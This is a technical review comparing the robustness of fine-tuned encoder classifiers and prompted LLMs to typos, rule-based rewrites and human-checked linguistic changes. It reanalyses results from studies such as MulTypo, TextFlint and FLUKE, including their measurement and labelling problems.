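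For the most heavily misspelled sentences, Sijan and colleagues also checked which words contained the errors. They compared the models in pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the items where one model is right and the other wrong. When the signal word itself was misspelled, the LLMs, particularly the larger ones, were right significantly more often than the encoders. When only the surrounding words were misspelled, most differences were not significant, but among those that were, XLM-R often beat the smaller LLMs.

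The LLMs' advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary text classification, where several words usually point to the label, than in event detection, where the label depends on one word.

The scoring may also have favoured the encoders. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the annotated signal word exactly, so an LLM that named the right event but left a grammatical ending off the Bangla word got no credit. Some of the encoders' lead on clean text may therefore come from copying words more exactly, which plain classification doesn't require.

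The evidence that larger LLMs lose less macro-F1 is weaker than Sijan and colleagues suggest. They cite Llama's average drop of 6.4 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.7 at 8 billion, but those figures come from prompts that included the event definitions. Without the definitions, the smaller Llama lost 4.9 points and the larger one 6.9. Gemma's larger version lost less than the smaller one under both prompts. The clean test set has fewer than 20 events per type on average, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

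The 1-billion-parameter LLMs are only about twice the size of XLM-R large, but they lost 5 to 6 points on average, compared with 11 for XLM-R large. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the LLMs' scores fell less. Their newer pretraining data may matter more, and so may their lower scores on clean text, since a model that already misses many events has fewer correct answers to lose. The lower clean scores don't explain the whole difference, because XLM-R large still lost a larger share of its clean score (16%) than the two smallest LLMs did (about 10% to 12%).

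### Typos in prompted LLMs

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of typos on LLMs without task training. It covers 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages. Nine are base models, and the other nine are the same models after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Each prompt contained three worked examples by default. The study did not test encoders, so it shows how much typos harm the performance of prompted LLMs but not whether they would harm that of specialists more.

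The researchers' program, MulTypo, imitates a person at a keyboard. It works in four steps:

1. It chooses a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because people make more errors in long words.
2. It chooses a position in the word, favouring the middle and end.
3. It replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps a letter. Replacements come from neighbouring keys, and swaps involve only letters typed with different hands.
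4. It halves that word's chance of selection and repeats until it reaches the target number of typos.

MulTypo does not alter numbers, and the researchers added no typing errors to the instructions. People judged 15 corrupted English sentences from each method and rated an average of 10 of MulTypo's as natural, compared with about 5 from a program that ignored keyboard layout.

The only task close to text classification was natural language inference, where scores fell less than on the other tasks. With typos in 10% of words, Qwen's score barely changed. Scores fell further at higher typo rates. Averaged over four languages, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 55.8% at a typo rate of 10%, 49.3% at 40% and 43.2% at 70%. Guessing scores 33.3% on this task, so the model lost more than half of its lead over guessing between the 10% and 70% rates, though few real messages have typos in 70%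 of their words.

Larger models often, but not always, lost a smaller share of their score. The table shows the relative drop in score for instruction-tuned models at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over all tasks and languages. The tasks include arithmetic and translation, so the figures are only a rough guide to classification.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
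| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the losses from typos, which were often at least as large as the base models'. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce them either, so users can't count on a longer prompt to make an LLM cope better with typos. A larger model would probably help, but isn't certain to.

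The effect of typos varied greatly by language. At the same typo rate, Qwen lost 5.6% of its score in English and 17.5% in Bengali (also called Bangla). Gemma lost nothing in English and 10.6% in Bengali. Results on Bangla event detection may therefore overstate how much typos would hurt LLMs in English. Neither study shows whether encoders also handle typos better in English.

Accuracy also depends on how a program generates typos. At a typo rate of 70%, Gemma 3 4B solved 38.8% of school arithmetic problems with MulTypo's keyboard-based errors and 12.0% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. The gap was much smaller on language inference, at 43.2% and 40.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had seen realistic errors in pretraining. If so, tests with random letter changes will exaggerate the harm from real typos, at least on some tasks.

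### When typos are evidence for a label

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, the same encoder as XLM-R in the Bangla study, to tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a Korean text. This specialist model did very well on clean student essays, but its performance fell to near chance once the typo rate passed 3%.

In the Bangla study, the base version of this encoder lost only about 9 points on average when 10% to 40% of words were misspelled. Part of the contrast arises because Kim and Lee added typos only to the machine-written texts, to imitate someone disguising an LLM's work. People make more spelling mistakes than LLMs do, so the added typos made these texts look more human.

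Typos greatly weakened Kim and Lee's own detector, KoLingProbe, which combines 47 measurements of a text, such as spacing habits and levels of politeness, in a set of small statistical models. Kim and Lee scored it by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher machine score than a random human-written one, so guessing gets 50%. On essays that an LLM had only edited, the AUROC fell from 85.1% on clean text to 41.8% at a typo rate of 10%, which means that the detector gave the human essay the higher machine score more often than not. On essays that an LLM had written from scratch, the AUROC fell less, from 91.2% to 68.8%.

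The texts were also more corrupted than the typo rate suggests, because Kim and Lee applied three kinds of error one after another, each at the stated rate: swapped consonants, wrong spacing and violations of a Korean spelling rule.

The result justifies caution about detectors that people have a reason to fool, but it is weak evidence about ordinary noise, which affects every class of text. When a shop sorts complaints, for example, customers with billing problems presumably mistype about as often as customers with late deliveries. The experiment also can't show that an LLM would have been more robust, because Kim and Lee didn't test any LLMs on typos. The one they prompted on clean essays, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, reached an AUROC of only 67.9% without examples.

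### Stable labels and unstable explanations

Only one of these studies, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared encoder classifiers with prompted LLMs on ordinary classification tasks with identical noise. The encoders' labels were almost perfectly stable. The researchers, who work at the software company Workday, tested BERT and RoBERTa against four prompted LLMs of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets (short sentiment phrases, news topics and full film reviews) and altered each text in 18 ways, which gave 64,800 cases across the six models.

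The alterations included swapped and deleted characters, deleted and shuffled words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. BERT kept the same label in 99.2% of cases and RoBERTa in 100.0%. The LLMs kept it in 96.1% to 98.5%.

The researchers were mainly interested in explanations. To find out which word mattered most to a label, they removed each word in turn and measured how far the label's probability fell:

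importance of a word = p(label, full text) − p(label, text without that word)

Suppose a classifier gives the double-charge complaint a 91% probability of being about billing. The probability falls to 70% without "charged" and to 85% without "card". "Charged" then has an importance of 21 points and "card" 6, so an interface would highlight "charged" as the reason for the label. After the alterations, the most important word changed in 47% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the LLMs. The encoders' rate was almost the same among cases where the label did not change.

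Zhang and colleagues use the term "inconsistency paradox" for cases where the label stays the same but the reason given for it changes. They report that auditors objected when correcting a typo changed the stated reason for flagging a record. They recommend large LLMs for regulated uses, even though they estimate that explanations from a 70-billion-parameter model cost 636 times as much as a single BERT call, their baseline.

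A simpler possible explanation for the encoders' results is that their classification layers were never trained. The paper names the HuggingFace software that ran the encoders but doesn't describe any training, and it gives no accuracy for any model. When that software loads a plain pretrained BERT as a classifier, it adds a classification layer with random weights, which the developer is supposed to train. Without training, the layer tends to give every text nearly the same scores. As in the results, the label would hardly ever change, but the top word would change often, because removing a word would shift the probabilities by tiny, arbitrary amounts.

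The paper doesn't establish that this happened, and it states that encoders met accuracy thresholds in the company's own applications. But BERT kept its label in essentially all 3,600 cases on the sentiment dataset, even though the alterations went as far as deleting a fifth of the words in short phrases. Such stability would be surprising in a trained model. In Neerudu and colleagues' test on the same dataset, changing 10% of characters lowered a trained BERT's accuracy by about 15 points, so at least about 15% of its labels must have changed. Accuracy on the 200 original texts per dataset would show whether the classifier had been trained, since an untrained one would be close to guessing.

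The measure of explanations also has problems. The paper defines the top word as a position in the text. If the researchers' program compared positions, deleting a word before the top word would count as a new explanation even when the same word stayed on top. That would fit the encoders' rates of 83% after deleting words and about 3% after substituting synonyms. When several words tied, the program chose the leftmost. An LLM so confident that no single missing word affected its probability would therefore always get the first word as its explanation and look very stable.

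The study is therefore weak evidence about whether specialists or prompted LLMs are more robust. It shows that specialists' labels were slightly more stable only if the encoders had been trained on the task; otherwise, it didn't test specialists.

### Training on noisy text

The usual remedy for a specialist model's weakness to typos is noise augmentation, which adds corrupted copies of the training texts with their labels unchanged. For example, a program might copy "You charged my card twice", labelled billing, as "You chraged my crad twice" and keep the label. Training on the copy then raises the billing score for the fragments that the tokeniser splits "chraged" into, which would otherwise be rare in the training data. The clean originals stay in the training set so that the model doesn't get worse at classifying correctly spelled text.

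In a related method, Sijan and colleagues added the labelled television transcripts to the newspaper sentences, which increased the training and validation data from 4,504 to 8,209 sentences, and retrained all the models. Each cell shows macro-F1 before and after retraining.

| Model | Clean news | Transcripts | Misspelled news |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 70.6 → 71.2 | 56.9 → 69.3 | 61.4 → 62.3 |
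| BanglaBERT large | 68.9 → 68.8 | 58.3 → 69.4 | 50.3 → 52.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 → 65.6 | 59.5 → 65.4 | 53.7 → 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 65.0 | 55.2 → 66.4 | 54.6 → 61.6 |

The encoders nearly closed their gap on transcripts, where both overtook the LLMs. XLM-R large's average drop fell from 11.4 points to 5.3. But learning to handle transcripts helped little with typing errors, as the encoders improved by only 1 to 2 points on misspelled text. A team that uses augmentation should therefore copy the errors it expects to receive, such as speech recognition errors for phone calls or realistic typos for chat messages.

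After training on noisy data, the LLMs became more accurate on all inputs, including clean text, most likely because they had more examples to learn from. Sijan and colleagues did not compare this with training on an equal number of extra newspaper sentences, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the noise. Suresh and colleagues' experiment with faulty transcripts left the same question open.

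Augmentation gives specialists a practical advantage that comparisons on clean training data don't measure. Anyone who can train a specialist can retrain it on corrupted copies of the training data, without new annotation and usually at low cost. Users of hosted LLMs often can't do the equivalent. The main danger is that a corruption changes a text's meaning, for example by turning "not" into "now", and the model then learns a wrong label. Leaving short function words uncorrupted avoids most such cases.

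Another option is to correct the text before classifying it. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4 to correct sentences by language learners, and three annotators preferred its corrections to human ones in about 70% of comparisons. It sometimes made changes they had not requested, such as translating the foreign words "frigo" and "amianto" into "fridge" and "asbestos". Such translations would probably help most classifiers, but they would remove the evidence needed by one that identifies a writer's native language. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether correction improves classification. Running an LLM on every message would also give up much of the cost advantage of a small specialist model.

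## Tests with rule-based rewriting

Besides adding typos, a program with a dictionary and some grammar rules can replace words, change numbers or insert sentences, so researchers can rewrite a whole test set without writing anything by hand. Some of these rules keep the correct label and others change it. If specialist models rely on shortcuts, they should do worst on texts whose label has changed, because most of the words stay the same.

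### GPT-3.5 against fine-tuned encoders

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a toolkit with 20 general rewriting rules and 60 task-specific ones. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used 66 of these rules to compare prompted GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) with specialist models fine-tuned on each task. The comparison covered 21 datasets with about 116,000 test samples, and GPT-3.5's scores are averages over three prompts.

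Several of the tasks, such as finding names in a text, are not text classification in the usual sense. The clearest results come from natural language inference, here with three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Take the pair "Two men repaired the old bridge" and "Two men repaired an old bridge", where the second sentence follows from the first. Three of the rules would change it like this:

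- AddSent adds a sentence that has no bearing on the answer, such as "The shop opens at nine", to the first sentence. The second sentence still follows.
- NumWord replaces a number, giving "Five men repaired an old bridge". This contradicts the first sentence.
- SwapAnt replaces a word with its opposite, giving "Two men repaired a new bridge". This is also a contradiction.

NumWord and SwapAnt work only on pairs that contain a suitable word, so each rule has its own set of original pairs, and a model's score on those pairs differs slightly from rule to rule.

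### An irrelevant sentence

The table shows percent accuracy on MNLI before and after AddSent. GPT-3.5 had no examples in its prompt. The last column gives the drop divided by the original accuracy minus chance, which is 33.3% with three labels.

| Model | Original | After AddSent | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.3 | 34.0 | 30.2 | 47% | 98% |
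| BERT-base | 84.4 | 55.3 | 29.1 | 34% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 71.0 | 19.7 | 22% | 34% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge | 91.6 | 71.7 | 19.9 | 22% | 34% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.5 | 79.7 | 9.7 | 11% | 17% |

GPT-3.5 and BERT are about equally robust when measured by the drop in points. But GPT-3.5 started much lower and fell to chance, while BERT kept almost half of its lead over chance. The other specialist models did better than both, and the gap between them and BERT is larger than the gap between BERT and GPT-3.5.

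On SNLI, a similar dataset, GPT-3.5 scored 34.1% after AddSent, with almost no difference between the three prompts. It probably gave nearly every pair the same label, so it may not have been guessing at random. For example, an unrelated sentence could have led it to answer that the premise neither implied nor contradicted the hypothesis.

Specialist models are not always more robust than large language models to inserted sentences. In a reading comprehension test, Chen and colleagues used a rule that adds a distracting sentence to the passage. BERT's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 32.5, while GPT-3.5's score, with one example in the prompt, fell only from 88.2 to 70.8.

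The result also depends on the version of the LLM. Many of the same researchers soon repeated the tests on more OpenAI models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had optimised for chat (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*). Without examples in the prompt, AddSent lowered this model's accuracy on MNLI by only 10 points, from 69.0% to 58.8%. With three examples, the drop was 26 points.

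The chat version was much worse at detecting changed numbers. NumWord lowered its accuracy from 70.1% to 22.4%, well below chance, compared with drops from 68.1% to 51.6% for text-davinci-003 and from 83.1% to 49.4% for BERT. Ye and colleagues concluded that newer models in the series were more capable but not consistently more robust. All of these models are now old, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to current LLMs, but the measurement problems would affect a test of any model.

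### Why BERT scored zero on MRPC

The most extreme result comes from MRPC, the paraphrase test. NumWord changes a number, so two sentences are no longer paraphrases even though nearly all their words are the same. Chen and colleagues report that BERT and DeBERTa fall from 91.1% to 0% under NumWord, while GPT-3.5 rises from 74.6% to 94.4%.

The specialists' figures for NumWord and SwapAnt seem to be in each other's columns. The exact original score, 91.14%, is 144 out of 158, and 158 is the number of SwapAnt pairs. No whole number out of the 402 NumWord pairs gives that percentage. GPT-3.5's figures fit the columns they are in. With the specialists' columns exchanged, the results are as follows, in percent:

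| Model | NumWord: original → rewritten | SwapAnt: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.6 → 0.0 | 91.1 → 0.0 |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.3 → 0.5 | 91.1 → 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 74.6 → 94.4 | 75.1 → 54.2 |

BERT's performance collapsed on the rewritten pairs. It classified every one as a paraphrase, as one would expect of a model that relies on shared words.

GPT-3.5's rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because the correct answer for every rewritten pair is "not a paraphrase". The model could have done well by detecting the changed numbers or by tending to answer "not a paraphrase" in general. Its accuracy on the whole of MRPC was only 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for BERT and about two thirds for always answering "paraphrase".

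The SwapAnt results can separate these explanations. According to Chen and colleagues, the original SwapAnt pairs are all paraphrases and the rewritten ones all contradictions. Accuracy on the original pairs is then simply the share that the model called paraphrases. On the rewritten pairs, that share is 100% minus the accuracy. The difference between the two shares measures how much the model responded to the change:

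response = A − (100 − A′) = A + A′ − 100

Here A and A′ are the accuracies, in percent, before and after rewriting. A model whose predictions don't change after rewriting scores 0, whatever its bias, and a perfect model scores 100.

| Model | Called paraphrases: original pairs | Called paraphrases: rewritten pairs | Response (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.1% | 100.0% | −8.9 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 75.1% | 45.8% | 29.3 |
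| GPT-3.5, one example | 62.0% | 30.4% | 31.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no examples | 89.8% | 23.8% | 66.0 |

GPT-3.5 responded to the antonyms, and its chat version responded more than twice as strongly as text-davinci-003. BERT did not respond to them and was even slightly more likely to call the rewritten pairs paraphrases, perhaps because they shared more words than the original pairs.

Adding one example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the rewritten pairs from 54.2% to 69.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the original pairs by 13 points. The example mostly made the model less likely to call any pair a paraphrase, and hardly changed its response to the rewriting.

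Such test sets can make a weak model look very accurate but easily fooled by antonyms. With one example in its prompt, the older model text-davinci-001 scored 98.2% on the original SwapAnt pairs from MNLI and 4.4% after the rewriting. Its accuracy on the full set of MNLI pairs was 39.9%, not far above chance, so it had probably answered almost every time that the second sentence follows from the first.

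The specialists also failed less completely on a larger dataset of duplicate questions from Quora. BERT scored 48.6% after NumWord and 57.0% after SwapAnt, compared with 73.2% and 65.3% for GPT-3.5. On both paraphrase datasets, prompted LLMs coped better with small edits that change the label, as predicted, but scores of zero are not typical.

### A model that is stable because it is poor

In TACRED, a test of relation extraction, a model reads a sentence that mentions two people, organisations or other things and has to name the relation between them, such as employer or place of birth. When a rule inserted an extra clause, GPT-3.5's F1 score fell by less than 2 points, from 20.4 to 18.8, while BERT's fell by 17 points, from 68.0 to 51.0.

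GPT-3.5 would be a poor choice for this task. BERT's lowest score under any of the four rules that Chen and colleagues applied to the whole test set was 48.7, about twice GPT-3.5's highest score on any version of the text. On 251 sentences about employment, GPT-3.5's score rose after rewriting, from 6.5 to 16.4, while BERT's fell from 91.8 to 78.3. Ranking the models by their drop in score would therefore put GPT-3.5 first here, although it got most of these sentences wrong.

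The design of some specialist models protects them from certain rewrites. SpanBERT, an encoder pretrained to predict whole phrases, scored 70.8 both before and after three rules that replace the names in a sentence. Its usual setup for this task replaces names with general types such as "person" before the model reads them, which would explain why the changes had no effect. Inserting a clause still lowered its score to 55.8.

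### Opinions about one thing among several

Restaurant reviews often praise one thing and criticise another. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model has to classify the opinion about one named thing only. Gui and colleagues give the example "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", with burgers as the target. Three rules test whether a model attends to the right opinion:

- ReverseTarget reverses the opinion about the target, giving "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries". The correct label changes.
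- ReverseNonTarget reverses the other opinion, giving "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries". The label stays the same.
- AddDiff adds opposite opinions about other things, such as slow service. The label again stays the same.

The table gives accuracy on restaurant reviews, in percent. Original scores vary slightly between rules, and those shown are for AddDiff.

| Model | Original | AddDiff | ReverseNonTarget | ReverseTarget |
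|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 89.5 | 55.3 | 47.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 92.1 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 92.6 | 89.5 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-base | 90.4 | 55.4 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| LCF-BERT, a variant built for this task | 90.3 | 85.8 | 61.2 | 54.8 |
| Microsoft's commercial service | 94.4 | 82.2 | 69.8 | 76.0 |

All six start within 5 points of each other, so the drops are easier to compare here than on MNLI or TACRED. Without examples, GPT-3.5 was about as fragile as BERT on the two rules that keep the label, but it did better than BERT on the rule that changes it. Giving it three examples raised its accuracy by 16 to 34 points on the rewritten reviews but by only about 3 on the originals. The examples may have made clear that the question was only about the target. They also helped on laptop reviews.

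This benefit did not extend to AddSent on MNLI, where three examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy both before and after rewriting but left the drop at 31 points. For a related model, text-davinci-002, Chen and colleagues report the same restaurant-review scores without examples as Ye and colleagues report with one example, so one of the tables must be mislabelled. The two groups' figures for text-davinci-003 agree.

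Building a specialist model for the task helped as much as adding examples to the prompt. AddDiff lowered plain BERT's score by 35 points and LCF-BERT's by less than 5.

Ordinary sentiment classification was much easier. On IMDB film reviews, the rules added a summary of the film or of a person in it, replaced names, or turned praise into a double negative. No rule lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 3.4 points, with or without examples in the prompt. Most specialists also lost little accuracy. On their worst rules, XLNet fell from 95.9% to 93.2% and BERT-large from 95.4% to 93.3%. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, lost about 6 points on its worst rule.

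According to the study's abstract, GPT-3.5's performance in sentiment analysis dropped by up to 43.59%. That figure can only come from the aspect-based tests. The IMDB results are more relevant to someone who classifies whole reviews, and they show no large difference between the two kinds of model.

### Five kinds of change on one task

A specialist that copes with one kind of change may fail on another. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tested five kinds on a single task, in which a model reads a table of facts and decides whether a statement about it is true, false or impossible to tell. One table describes a comic series that began in May 2018. The changes to the statements included:

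- typos, such as "comci series";
- negation, such as "isn't a long-term comic series";
- numbers, such as "over 10 years" in place of "over 5 years";
- locations, such as a publisher in the UK in place of Asia;
- paraphrases.

Typos and paraphrases keep the correct answer, while the other three usually change it.

The specialist was a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned only on unchanged statements. The LLMs had no examples in their prompts. The table gives the LLMs' accuracy in percent before and after the change. For RoBERTa, it gives only the accuracy after the change, because the paper doesn't report its accuracy on the unchanged versions of the same statements.

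| Model | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases | Average after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 70.6 → 63.0 | 77.3 → 70.0 | 69.0 → 63.0 | 74.0 → 65.0 | 79.0 → 69.3 | 66.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.0 → 51.0 | 69.0 → 53.0 | 68.7 → 62.7 | 71.6 → 61.0 | 70.0 → 60.3 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 59.0 → 54.0 | 63.6 → 51.6 | 64.6 → 49.6 | 67.0 → 57.0 | 60.0 → 54.3 | 53.3 |

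The specialist's average was in the middle. It was worst on negation, where Flan-T5 beat it by 23 points, but had the highest score on numbers and locations. Flan-T5's developers had already trained it on other inference datasets, so it is not a typical prompted LLM. Gupta and colleagues tested the LLMs on only 300 statements of each kind, so differences of a few points in a single column could be due to chance.

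Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-3.5's average drop from 12 points to 8 and raised its average on changed statements to 64.2%, slightly above RoBERTa's. LLaMA-2-70B improved by 9 points on changed statements and 8 on unchanged ones, so it mostly got better at the task in general.

The researchers also tried prompts that warned GPT-3.5 about one kind of change and showed it examples. The prompt about typos worked best, raising the average to 67.1% with gains on all five kinds. The prompts about the other four kinds averaged between 61% and 63%, no better than ordinary worked examples, and those about numbers and locations did not help with those changes. The evidence that warnings themselves make an LLM more robust is therefore weak.

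### Training on several kinds of change

Gupta and colleagues then trained RoBERTa further on 500 changed statements, using only one kind of change in each training run. This often raised accuracy on that kind of change and lowered it on others. Training on changed locations raised accuracy on them from 70.2% to 86.1%, but lowered it on typos from 57.3% to 47.4% and on the ordinary test from 72.7% to 55.8%. Changing a location or number usually makes a true statement false, so the model may have learned to answer "false" too readily. That would also explain why training on locations helped with numbers and training on numbers helped with locations.

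Mixing 500 statements of each kind worked better:

| Test | Before | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Tables from new domains | 62.3 | 59.2 |
| Typos | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Negation | 46.9 | 66.1 |
| Numbers | 67.2 | 82.0 |
| Locations | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| Paraphrases | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Average accuracy over the five kinds of change rose by 8.5 points to 70.2%, higher than any LLM's average in the tests described here. All the gain came from negation, numbers and locations, the changes that usually alter the answer. Accuracy did not improve on typos and paraphrases, and it fell by 3 points on tables from new domains.

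The order matters if a developer trains the model on the kinds one after another instead of mixing them. The best order raised the average by 4.4 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.9 because the model partly forgot what it had learned earlier.

Mixed training probably doesn't protect against changes missing from the mixture. The researchers tested this with about 100 statements in which two words were swapped, such as "Josh Groban was inside born of the US". Accuracy was 79% before any mixed training. It fell to 73.4% after training with 100 statements of each kind, then rose slightly to 74.6% with 500. The researchers report that more mixed training made the model more robust to word swaps, but these results are no evidence of an improvement over the model without mixed training. With so few test items, the fall from 79% could be due to chance.

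Fine-tuning on a mixture of changed statements also improved GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, a small open LLM, but not a smaller version of Flan-T5. This supports treating model size and training on the task's likely changes as separate factors.

### What rules cannot guarantee

A rewritten text is a fair test only if it reads naturally and has the right label. TextFlint filters its output with automatic scores, including how predictable the text is to GPT-2, how many words have changed and how similar the meaning is, as measured by another model. These scores can detect garbled text, but they can't determine whether the label is right. For example, replacing "two" with "five" leaves a sentence fluent and close to the original, but may change the correct label.

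Even a rule designed to change the label can fail. For example, suppose a table shows that a comic series began in 2018, and a statement says it has run for "over 5 years". Changing this to "over 10 years" makes the statement false, but changing it to "over 3 years" leaves it true. If the table gave no dates, the statement could not be verified with any of the three numbers. A program that labels every changed number a contradiction would mislabel such cases and count a model's correct answers as errors.

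Some rules also produce text that nobody would write. One TextFlint rule turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". Gui and colleagues intended this rule for part-of-speech tagging, where the sentence is still a reasonable test, but it would be a poor test of most text classifiers. Another rule turns "I love NLP" into "I don't hate NLP". Both sentences are arguably positive, but they would probably not get the same star rating.

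Gui and colleagues also had people rate how plausible and grammatical each rule's output was. These ratings show which rules are generally reliable but don't remove the sentences that a rule got wrong. If 5% of the texts in a label-preserving test had the wrong label, a perfect classifier would appear to lose 5 points, more than GPT-3.5 lost under any of the rules on film reviews.

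## Tests with human-checked linguistic changes

Unlike a rule, a person can tell whether an altered text still makes sense and still has the right label. For *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite test texts and paid crowd workers to check the results. They ran specialists and prompted LLMs on the same tests, which makes this the most direct recent comparison of the two, and concluded that the LLMs are more robust overall. This is probably right, but the difference is much smaller than it appears in their summary table, and it disappears on one of the four tasks.

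### How the tests work

FLUKE covers 17 kinds of change, most of which GPT-4o made only once per text:

- Surface form: spelling, capital letters and punctuation.
- Words: synonyms and invented words, derived words ("assassinated" for "killed"), compounds ("brand-new" for "new"), old-fashioned words, added opinion words, and linking words such as "because".
- Grammar: passive voice, swapped roles ("Bob sued Bill" becomes "Bill sued Bob"), and lists joined by "and".
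- Meaning: negation, from a plain "not" to "seldom" or "fearless".
- Whole sentences: casual style, Singlish (the English-based creole of Singapore), shorter or longer versions, and names and objects from other parts of the world.

Each task has about 100 edited texts for each kind of change. The first task is to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The second is to decide whether the last turn of a dialogue contradicts the earlier ones. The third, coreference, is to choose which of two candidates a pronoun refers to. The fourth is to find the names in a sentence and sort them into types such as person or location.

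Crowd workers first judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested change and produced a sensible text. They accepted 93% of the casual rewrites but only 50% of the derived words. The researchers report these checks for 14 of the 17 kinds of change, all except spelling, capitals and punctuation. Where a change could alter the correct label, workers also relabeled the text. Negation changed the label of 53% of the film reviews, so automatically reversing every label would have mislabeled almost half of them.

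Some of the new labels are still debatable. Workers were instructed to treat "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, although the writer might have liked the film.

The specialists were BERT, GPT-2 and T5, with 110 to 220 million parameters each. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest Llama 3.1, and the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, all prompted without examples. The study included no fine-tuned LLM and no stronger encoder such as DeBERTa, which was much more robust than BERT to some of the rule-based changes. Its results for specialists therefore cover only older, smaller models.

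### A score that counts changes in both directions

Otmakhova and colleagues measure unrobustness, U, which counts every item whose correctness changes:

U = (items that go from right to wrong + items that go from wrong to right) / all items

Suppose a model classifies ten film reviews, then the same reviews in casual English:

| Reviews | Original | Casual version | Counts towards U |
|---|---|---|---|
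| 1 to 6 | Right | Right | No |
| 7 and 8 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | No |

Accuracy falls 10 points, from 80% to 70%, but U is 30%. With two labels and an edit that preserves the label, U equals the flip rate.

When the edit changes the correct label, U counts the items on which the model keeps its old answer. A model that ignored negation would have a U of 53% on the negated reviews, because negation changed the correct label for that share of them. Always giving the same answer therefore doesn't improve a model's U, at least on the tests that change labels.

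### Results on the four tasks

The table gives the average U in percent over the 17 kinds of change, and lower is better. The last column, which is not in the paper, weights all tasks equally.

| Model | Sentiment | Coreference | Dialogue | Entities | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.5 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-2 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| T5 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
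| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 9.0 |

The models' ranking depends on the task. GPT-5 had the lowest U on sentiment and coreference but did worse than all three specialists on entities. Claude 3.5 had the highest U on sentiment.

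The results for single changes are imprecise. For example, BERT's U for misspelled film reviews is 4.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The averages are more precise, but the paper calculates their intervals by averaging the limits for single tests, which makes them too wide. The interval for BERT's average on sentiment is 3.5% to 12.7%. Treating the roughly 1,640 edited reviews as one sample would give about 5.3% to 7.7%, though this is somewhat too narrow if the same reviews appear in several tests.

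### Where the sentiment changes come from

Because U ignores direction, it can't show whether a model's accuracy fell. The first version of FLUKE, from April 2025, used another score that does:

weighted change = (B − A) × log(A) / log(100)

Here A and B are accuracy before and after the edit, in percent. Each test has a known number of items, so one can work out how many answers the model gained or lost overall. Combining this with U then gives the two directions separately:

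right to wrong = (items that changed + net loss) / 2

For example, Claude 3.5 had a weighted change of +3.91 on 100 reviews with old-fashioned words. That corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 90% to 94%. Its U was 8%, so six answers became right and two became wrong. The two versions' scores are arithmetically compatible for all six models and 17 changes on this task, so they evidently describe the same answers. Adding up the 17 tests gives totals that the paper doesn't report:

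| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80 | 28 | −3.2 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 39 | −2.8 |
| T5 | 68 | 19 | −3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 23 | −1.4 |
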